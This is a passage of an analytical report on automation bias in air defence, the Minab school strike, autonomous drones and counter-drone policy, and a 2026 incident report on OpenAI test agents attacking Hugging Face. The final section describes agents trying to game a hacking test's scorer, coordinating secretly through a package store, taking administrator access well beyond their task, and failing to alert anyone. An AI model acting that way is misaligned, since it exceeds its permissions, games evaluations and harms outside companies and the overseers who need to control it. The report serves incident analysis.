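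Patriot's real error rate was far below 1%. Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The rate per sighting was even lower, since the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements by American units in the whole campaign, so the two errors were 18% of the total. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 1% of engagements.

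A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. In the example with 2 missiles, a second sensor with the same error rates would repeat an average of 0.1 of the 10 false alarms and confirm an average of 1.8 true ones, so 95% of confirmed alarms would be real. But if a descending jet looks like a missile to both sensors, and the second repeats half of the false alarms, only 27% of confirmed alarms would be real. The agreement between the units that tracked the F/A-18 was probably closer to the second case.

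Firing can be the right choice even when most alarms are false. When an alarm has a 16% chance of being real, a crew that has to decide at once should fire if letting a missile through is more than about five times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. That may well be true for a ballistic missile heading for a barracks, like the one that Patriot failed to stop at Dhahran in 1991. It is less likely to be true for an anti-radiation missile aimed at a single radar. A crew that can wait a few seconds may learn enough to identify the target before deciding.

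### How the crews learned to trust the software

Hawley's study began because Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traces that trust to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 strengthened a culture of reacting fast and not questioning the system. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions.

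Laboratory experiments have found automation bias in people with no such training, but these crews had learned the bias as part of the job. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. *Machine Failing* uses the 2003 accidents as another case study for its argument that developers know too little about how soldiers use their weapons. Hawley's history partly supports this, but the tests had found the fault, so ignorance was only part of the problem.

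The inquiries recommended changes to equipment as well as to the crew's role:

- The Defense Science Board wanted a repair of the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and better links between air defence units.
- It also wanted operators to have more control over engagements, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. In Hawley's extracts from its full report, the training was to include confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed.
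- The British inquiry asked for more research into how the Tornado's IFF system could fail. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added two recommendations of his own, an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

The Army then rewrote Patriot's software and added a coordination centre at battalion level, so that two people in a van would no longer make the decision alone. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the first operational test. The test crews had not met their training goals, so the test could not show whether the new arrangement would work with a well-prepared crew, but it did show that giving people more authority achieves little if they lack the skill to use it. Hawley later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated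 system" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's air defence system, which combines radar, computers and missiles much like Patriot does. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the stress the crew was under. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had attacked another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

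According to CSET, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. If they had accepted what the system showed, the passengers would have lived. The Patriot crew in Kuwait did accept what its system showed, and two airmen died. Telling operators to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would therefore have prevented only one of these accidents.

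The display's design may have contributed to the crew's mistake. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read a series of figures on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, which is much harder during a gun battle than at a desk. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes when the missiles hit it. The ship's crew had much more time than either estimate for the Tornado, but they used it to confirm a false belief.

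### Two services, similar machines

CSET compares how the two services use their systems. Both Patriot and Aegis can leave identification to people, identify targets and ask people to engage them, or fire by themselves unless somebody stops them. The services' habits differed more than the machines did:

| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favours decisions by people |
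| Who handles a track | Two people in a van | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Training | Routine drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment such as IFF may fail |
| How people failed | They accepted a wrong classification | They misread correct information |

CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. That person was in the loop, but the habits in the table's left column made approval nearly automatic. CSET concludes that an organisation's rules and training can create or reduce automation bias, and that neither service's approach removes the risk.

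The table partly compares an army before its accidents with a navy that had already learned from one. CSET's evidence for the Navy's scepticism includes a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. Dietterich, citing Scharre, reports that the Navy adopted the practices of high-reliability organisations on its Aegis cruisers because of that accident. Crews following the manual were also supposed to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it gave no correct IFF reply and time was short. The crew that shot down the Tornado treated a missing reply in much the same way.

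### USS Gettysburg

A more recent case also involved Aegis. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. It mistook two returning F/A-18s for cruise missiles. Its first missile destroyed one jet just after the two crew members ejected. Another passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

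TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the investigators' finding that the ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the voyage, but the sailors on watch did not know that it wasn't working that night. They also found that the data link that shares aircraft positions was unreliable. A helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the launches. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped to plan that day's air operations.

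The team was larger than Patriot's but still made the error, because its members were all missing the same information. A context-aware system might have helped by alerting the crew that a missing IFF reply was no longer informative. The software fault behind part of the IFF problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives.

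The investigators held the captain responsible. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, though they accepted that some of the events leading up to it were beyond the captain's control and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy did not disclose the names or any punishments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who had left the IFF fault in place were also held responsible.

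### The shots nobody fired

The Patriot inquiries cannot show how often supervision works. Suppose crews in Iraq saw 100 friendly aircraft marked as missiles and fired on two, so their supervision worked 98% of the time. If they instead saw only two and fired on both, it failed every time. The loss of two aircraft is consistent with either case, but the two cases would justify very different decisions about keeping people in the loop.

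Armed forces rarely publish cases in which an operator looked again and held fire. They could record every alarm and the crew's response, as airlines collect reports of near misses. Such records would also show how often crews wrongly rejected real threats, an error that more sceptical crews would make more often. The Defense Science Board warned that even for accidents, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

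### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The missiles were Tomahawks, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). A Tomahawk flies to a preset target, so this case differs from one in which an autonomous weapon picks the wrong object. The dispute is over how the school got onto the target list and why nobody removed it.

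The school building had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times. The school later had its own website. In March, unnamed sources told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military's initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error. The military had missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

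*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines data from many sources and cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

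Sources disagree on how much reliance on AI contributed to the strike on a school in Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, goes further than the officials did. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from outdated information. Lawfare notes that the strike came days after the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and that this timing led to speculation that the company's Claude Gov model was partly to blame. No such dispute preceded earlier mistaken American strikes, such as one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan.

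Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the middle position that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but turned it into strikes faster and left fewer chances to check it. This fits the known facts best, though the claim about checking remains unproven. The wall had stood for about ten years, so haste in February 2026 cannot explain why nobody had corrected the record before, but it could explain why the last check missed the error. To settle that, investigators would have to publish how long a person spent on this target and whether analysts would have compared new images with old ones without Maven.

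Little of this is official:

- The United States opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), but has not published its findings. Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes.
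- The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike.
- A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports.
- The Pentagon has published no finding on what Maven contributed. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if that is right, it leaves open whether the person checked anything.

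Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with public maps and send mismatches to a person. Such a check might well have flagged a school that had its own website. But if the software relied on the same outdated database as the target list, it would probably miss the same mistake.

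## Field observation: autonomous drones and the defences against them

Investigators of the Patriot accidents could question the crews and read the system's records, but a drone that hits an enemy city leaves only wreckage, perhaps some video, and an entry in the defender's statistics. Most public evidence on autonomous drones comes from sources like these, and most of it is from the Ukrainian side of one war.

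### What examiners have found in the wreckage

*Last-mile guidance*, in which a pilot picks the target and software locks on for the final approach, is the best-established form of autonomy. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and locks on from 400 metres away, it needs no pilot input for the last 20 seconds, so it will still arrive if jamming or a hill cuts the link. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine.

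It is harder to establish that a drone chooses its own target, because the same computer can either pick the target or steer the last stretch of the flight. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists several weapons that carry the Jetson Orin, the minicomputer from the Zaporizhzhia drones. A Shahed attack drone found in June 2025 used one to compare its camera images with stored models. Militarnyi leaves open which of the two jobs the comparison served. The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, can recognise objects and steer itself into them, but it also has a two-way link over the mobile network, so an operator may be able to step in.

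CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements contradict each other unless "end-to-end" is the stricter term, covering a drone that also plans its own route and decides how to strike.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger because the drones had no antennas and examiners could read the software. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the New York Times article behind the earlier accounts, that air defence commanders first guessed from the computers and missing antennas that the drones were autonomous, and that further investigation confirmed it. Nvidia identified the computer from the newspaper's photographs, which is useful confirmation from a company outside the war, but the account of the code still comes from Ukrainian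 officials and experts.

Other reports have less evidence behind them. The source for Ukraine's tests of self-targeting drones in Crimea is a former minister's statement. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use "an autonomous guidance system". The phrase could mean that the drones chose their targets or only that they navigated without satellites, and Kryzhanivska notes that only some of the Russian designs can choose targets.

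A drone part can be hard to interpret even when researchers have it in a laboratory. Early in October, Ukrainian intelligence announced that it had found an American-made sensor in Russia's new jet-powered drone and that the sensor made autonomous navigation more accurate (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone*). Two weeks later, a journalist visited a Defence Ministry laboratory that was examining a magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field, with a chip from the same maker. The researchers suspected that it helped drones stay on course, but they were still investigating its purpose and did not know whether Russia would fit it to many drones or only a few (Laichter, 2026, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*).

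There is little public evidence of drones that coordinate with each other. The Zaporizhzhia group transmitted nothing. The size of an attack does not show whether the drones exchanged information, even in the August attack in which Moscow's mayor counted some 600 Ukrainian drones heading for the city, according to OPB's *Ukraine launches one of its largest aerial attacks of the war* (2026). CSIS describes people coordinating packages of reconnaissance, bomber and attack drones. A typical strike by a single small drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

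Even less is publicly documented about the Middle East. Israel has long made the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives at them, so weapons that find their own targets are not new there. ABC News reported that activists at the November talks in Geneva said armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not widely used. The activists cited no evidence from particular strikes, and the best-known earlier case, in Libya, is disputed.

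### From detection to assessment

A layered defence puts several kinds of sensor and weapon between a drone and its target, so that what one layer misses another may catch. Whatever the weapon, the crew and its software have to complete six steps:

1. *Detect.* Radars, microphones, cameras and radio receivers pick up something in the air. Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, also takes in reports that civilians send through a chatbot. The sensors work automatically, but radio receivers miss a drone that transmits nothing.
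2. *Track.* Software joins the separate sightings into one path and predicts where the object is going. People seldom need to do this by hand.
3. *Identify.* Software compares speed, size and shape with known types and checks the positions of friendly aircraft. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so many objects in the sky are its own. Doubtful cases go to a person.
4. *Assign.* Somebody chooses a weapon: a jammer, a machine gun on a truck, a turret, an interceptor drone, a missile or a fighter aircraft. Software can propose a match, but a person has to weigh what else may be coming and what lies below.
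5. *Engage.* A turret's software aims the gun, and an interceptor's software may steer the last stretch. A person is normally in or on the loop, and reports on the Kyiv turrets leave open which.
6. *Assess.* The crew checks whether the drone fell, where the debris went and whether to fire again. A track that disappears from the radar may mean a hit, or only that the drone has dropped behind a building.

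Automation has gone furthest in tracking and aiming, which are mostly geometry. The decisions in steps 3 and 4 depend on context, and these decisions went wrong with the Tornado and the F/A-18s.

New interceptors move more of step 5 to software. An interceptor usually chases a drone and hits it from behind, but on 8 December Ukraine announced that an AI-guided one had destroyed a jet-powered Geran-5 head-on (Laichter, 2026, *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*). In a made-up example, an interceptor flying at 80 metres per second cannot catch a jet flying at 120 from behind, but the two approach each other head-on at 200 metres per second. The gap then shrinks by 50 metres in the quarter of a second a pilot might take to react, so a person can choose the target but can hardly steer the interceptor in the final moments. A single announced success does not show how often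 the method works.

### Why jamming fails against a drone without a link

A jammer drowns out a signal that a receiver needs. Jamming cuts an ordinary drone off from its pilot's commands or from the satellite signals it uses to find its position. A drone that takes no commands and steers by comparing its camera image with stored pictures needs neither signal, so jamming them does not stop it.

Such a drone still has to find its way between landmarks. Its gyroscopes measure turns, but small errors add up, and a heading error of one degree puts the drone about 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres. An independent heading from a magnetometer can limit the error, and matching the camera image to a stored picture can remove much of what remains. Defenders can try to obscure the camera's view with smoke or darkness, or they can destroy the drone. This is why American buyers want not only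 jammers but also "hard kill" weapons, such as guns and interceptors, that physically stop a drone, as Defense-Aerospace's *Defense memo orders JIATF 401 under Army leadership to fast-track acquisition* explains.

Jamming a drone with last-mile guidance works before the pilot has selected a target but may have no effect afterwards. The defender therefore has to be able to jam the drone at a greater distance than the one at which it can lock on.

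A drone that resists jamming isn't necessarily autonomous. Some pilots control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt. According to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers attribute the improvement to upgraded satellite guidance. Defenders would often be wrong to conclude from failed jamming that a weapon was selecting its own targets.

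### How many drones the defence stops

Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). Interceptor drones contributed to the rise, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 aircraft of various types, according to Ukrainian accounts collected in *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that got through began to grow.

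In October Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones of all kinds and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Since the autumn Ukrainian officials have also given separate rates for jet-powered drones. In the week of 22 to 28 November Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126 of them, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), a digest of Ukrainian news reports. The most recent rate is 80%, from the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, who told reporters that even the remaining 20% was "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

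| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other long-range drones stopped | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 30 September | 84% | not given | Air Force |
| October | 66% | 89% | General Staff |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% | General Staff |
| Stated 6 December | 80% | not given | Commander-in-chief |

The defence against propeller drones hardly changed, so jets account for nearly all of the decline since March. If Ukraine had stopped both kinds of Shahed at the 89% rate in October, about 710 would have got through instead of 1,614. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got through in the November week. Jets therefore made up about 78% of the drones that got through, compared with 57% of those launched.

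The rates in the table are not fully comparable. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) includes drones "shot down or jammed" in the September figure, while the November reports describe jets as shot down and other drones as "neutralised". Counts also depend on whether decoys are included. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 long-range drones for October, 2,284 more than the General Staff. The ministry included the smaller Gerbera drones and Parodiya decoys, which probably explains the difference. Both counts come from the organisations whose performance they measure.

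These figures don't show which weapon works best. The General Staff credits aircraft, missile units, mobile gun crews, drone operators and electronic warfare together. The total for interceptor drones doesn't include the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a hit rate. Sky Sentinel has had reported successes in Kyiv, but there is no count of the drones it missed.

Cost figures are even scarcer, and a weapon's price alone can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, if an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits 30% of the time, each drone it destroys costs $10,000 on average. If the hit rate against jets is 10%, the cost rises to $30,000. Ukraine's monthly announcements don't include the prices or hit rates needed to calculate the real cost. In the United States, Perennial Autonomy has won a three-year contract worth up to $500 million for AI-driven counter-drone systems, according to a report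 carried by UAS Magazine, but the unit price can't be calculated without the number of systems.

### How much of the surprise comes from autonomy

Weapons that don't choose their own targets can be harder to stop than autonomous ones. Ukraine intercepted 26 of the ballistic and hypersonic missiles Russia launched from September to November, only 8% of the total, according to a Kyiv Post analysis of Air Force data cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). People choose a ballistic missile's target before launch, but its speed makes it hard to hit even when a defender can calculate where it will land.

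The self-targeting drones at Zaporizhzhia were more predictable than their description suggests, because people programmed each one to fly to a particular place. Local officials told Kramer that the tests had targeted military recruitment offices and the fuel pumps and tanks at petrol stations, so a defender could guess where to put guns. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the fatal drone as a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to follow specific objects. Because its computer was unencrypted, examiners could learn which objects, which is more than they could have learned about a human pilot's intentions.

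The fatal drone chose a fairly predictable type of target, but nobody could foresee that it would fail to get round a building. This drone's most dangerous surprise was closer to a navigation accident than to a "Terminator" film. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, fears that people will be living in such a film in a few years, and he may prove right about later weapons.

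The number of drones has so far been a bigger problem for the defence than their unpredictability. Russia launched about 1,960 attack drones and decoys in the last full week of November, or 280 a day. A defence that stopped 90% of them would still let 28 through a day, even if it knew every target in advance.

Cheap parts could make autonomy spread quickly. Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian guidance systems run on a single-board computer costing about $100. Fitting one to every drone launched that week would have cost roughly $200,000. The systems also need cameras, images and working software, but price is unlikely to hold Russia back.

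Much of the remaining surprise comes from the people on the other side who modify the drones. Researchers at the Ukrainian laboratory told Laichter that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can introduce another modification after two or three. A countermeasure may therefore arrive after the drone it was meant for has been modified twice. The jets roughly fit this pattern. They arrived in large numbers in July, and Ukraine's success rate against them was around 80% by early December. Harasym and colleagues blame the delay on Ukrainian leaders who failed to anticipate what Russian factories would produce, a failure that has little to do with artificial intelligence.

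Autonomy and human adaptation may be starting to combine. Russia sent some 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, although drones are more effective at night. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst cited by Kryzhanivska, thinks Russia is using the city to calibrate AI guidance and is judging the results from residents' online videos. This is plausible, because cameras work better by day and a drone without a link cannot send back its own pictures. But Luzghin also mentions intimidation as a motive, and daytime raids would intimidate residents whatever guidance system the drones used. Software recovered from several of these drones would be better evidence than the time of day.

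### Errors and deaths missing from the record

Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, because a drone that works as intended destroys much of the evidence. The two Molniyas that officials showed to the New York Times had survived largely intact. If faulty drones are also more likely to behave strangely, the wreckage will make the type look more erratic than it is. The type could also look less erratic than it is, because a drone that attacks the wrong object and explodes may look like one that a person aimed there.

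Calculating an error rate also requires a count of all the flights, and Russia has not published how many self-targeting drones it launched at Zaporizhzhia. The three deaths show that such a drone can kill civilians near its target, but they are not enough to establish whether it does so more or less often than a piloted drone or an artillery shell. The argument over whether these weapons are safer depends on that comparison.

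Investigators sometimes have the wreckage and still don't know the cause. In August 2026 a decoy drone exploded near a gas pipeline in Bulgaria. Bulgaria's defence minister saw no reason to think it was intentional, and Ukraine denied deliberately targeting the country. In its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War could not explain why a decoy carried explosives. A navigation fault, jamming or a programming mistake could send a drone to the wrong country.

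Civilian harm is also hard to attribute when a defence succeeds. That same month, a Russian governor said that debris from Ukrainian drones had killed six people in a town on the Black Sea, according to PBS's *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (2026). If the debris fell because air defences hit the drones, those hits would appear as successes in an interception table. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from Ukraine's self-targeting tests in Crimea, but this is weak evidence that nobody died, because Russia controls the territory and Ukraine cannot send a forensic team there.

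### The American response

Unauthorised drones fly over military bases in the United States, some reportedly in coordinated groups, and officials fear that foreign states are using them to spy. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that protecting important sites from drones needed immediate attention (*Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*).

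The main body responsible is Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which the Army leads. It replaced an earlier joint office in 2025, and its founding memorandum, reproduced by Small Wars Journal, provides for a review after 36 months. The task force buys equipment, sets common standards and connects the Pentagon with other agencies, but it does not decide each engagement. Guidance signed in December 2025 lets base commanders act against a drone before it crosses the perimeter, according to ExecutiveGov, so the person who decides is usually at the base.

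In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth placed the task force under a single manager for uncrewed systems. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) set out the manager's powers in *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager has authority over purchases, testing and safety certification, and can halt the fielding of any system, but has no authority over how forces use the weapons. The same office therefore has to deliver drones quickly and set the safety standards that might delay them.

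Hegseth followed with a directive dated 28 September and released on 2 October. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it orders officials to treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks and aims to cut security approval for tested systems from months to days or weeks. A revised version dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the revision also dropped a line about a lawyer's help in coordinating fielding reviews. Legal reviews continue and go to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, so the revision may only change which office is involved.

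The rule that delays be recorded could matter more. Slow approval leaves bases exposed, and a log of delays would show where requests are held up. But reviewers have good reasons to refuse some requests, because jammers can interfere with aircraft and telephones, and guns drop debris. An official who holds back an unsafe jammer would appear in the log, which creates an incentive to approve it. A second log, of false alarms and near misses, would balance that incentive.

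The largest change, still at the planning stage, is the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September to bring scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, with a target date of 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon intends to ask Congress for the necessary law. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the November memo that Vincent obtained. Funding may come sooner. The 2027 budget request includes about $54 billion for the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group, which previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts.

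Hegseth argues that Ukraine shows the need for a system built to adapt, more than for any one type of drone. The interception record supports this. CSIS adds, however, that Ukraine's Delta grew from a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in 2016, and that American programmes tend to fail because they start from a grand concept at the top. Hegseth promises to move decisions and money closer to front-line units, and a new headquarters could help or hinder that. In the year between the announcement and the target date, an adversary working at the pace the Ukrainian laboratory describes could modify its drones four to six times.

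## Incident reports: AI agents that broke into real computer systems in 2026

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had built the agents and was testing how well they could hack, but nobody had told them to attack another company. The agents left records of their actions, messages and written reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying them. METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the fullest public account of an attack by AI agents that no person ordered.

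### The attack on Hugging Face

Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string of text from a piece of software by exploiting one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not reveal the text. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and one discovered that it could leave messages for the others in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July.

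They soon divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Recruiters persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. The agents also adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO, though these did not always have much effect. One agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

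On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Early the next morning it found a way to make the company's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours, more than 90% took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

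### A motive nobody would have guessed

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this. The attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing, because they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

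A defender would not have reached this explanation by asking who benefits from an attack. The explanation also relies on another AI's classification of what the agents wrote. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the classifier labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, but METR had no time to check these labels carefully.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Only 198 of the test's 898 tasks were unsolved, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Giving agents credit for reporting that a task cannot be done might be an easy way to prevent some of this behaviour.

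Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and a third vetoed this as social engineering, although that third agent was probably taking part in the break-in itself. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

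### Who noticed, and when

People had several chances to stop the agents, the first of them more than six weeks before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to agents scanning the internal network | They advised that the test need not stop |
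| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken over the package store | They rebuilt it, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security tools raised alarms | Staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | Staff investigated, began stopping the tests and linked the two cases the next day |

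The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and had gained administrator access to a research cluster there by 19 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it discovered that it was the source of the breach when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. It concedes in its report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", an admission that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)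 also highlights.

The defenders had hours to prevent the worst of this attack, although people often describe attacks on networks as too fast for human control. Single actions took seconds, but the defenders still had far more time than the gun crew in the time budget, which had 100 seconds. OpenAI's staff also had the authority to stop the test in June, but they did not understand what they were seeing. A rule set beforehand, such as halting any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, would not have depended on somebody understanding why that mattered.

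### What AI contributed to the defence

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in was first revealed by a system that uses a language model to sort the company's security alerts. The system did not get a person to act in time, however. Several tools had produced warnings, but nobody raised their priority or put them together while the attack was at its height, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later timeline by the IT firm noze. The attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

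AI was more useful after the attack. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers. At one minute per action, one analyst would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them. Hugging Face's AI agents reconstructed the events in hours.

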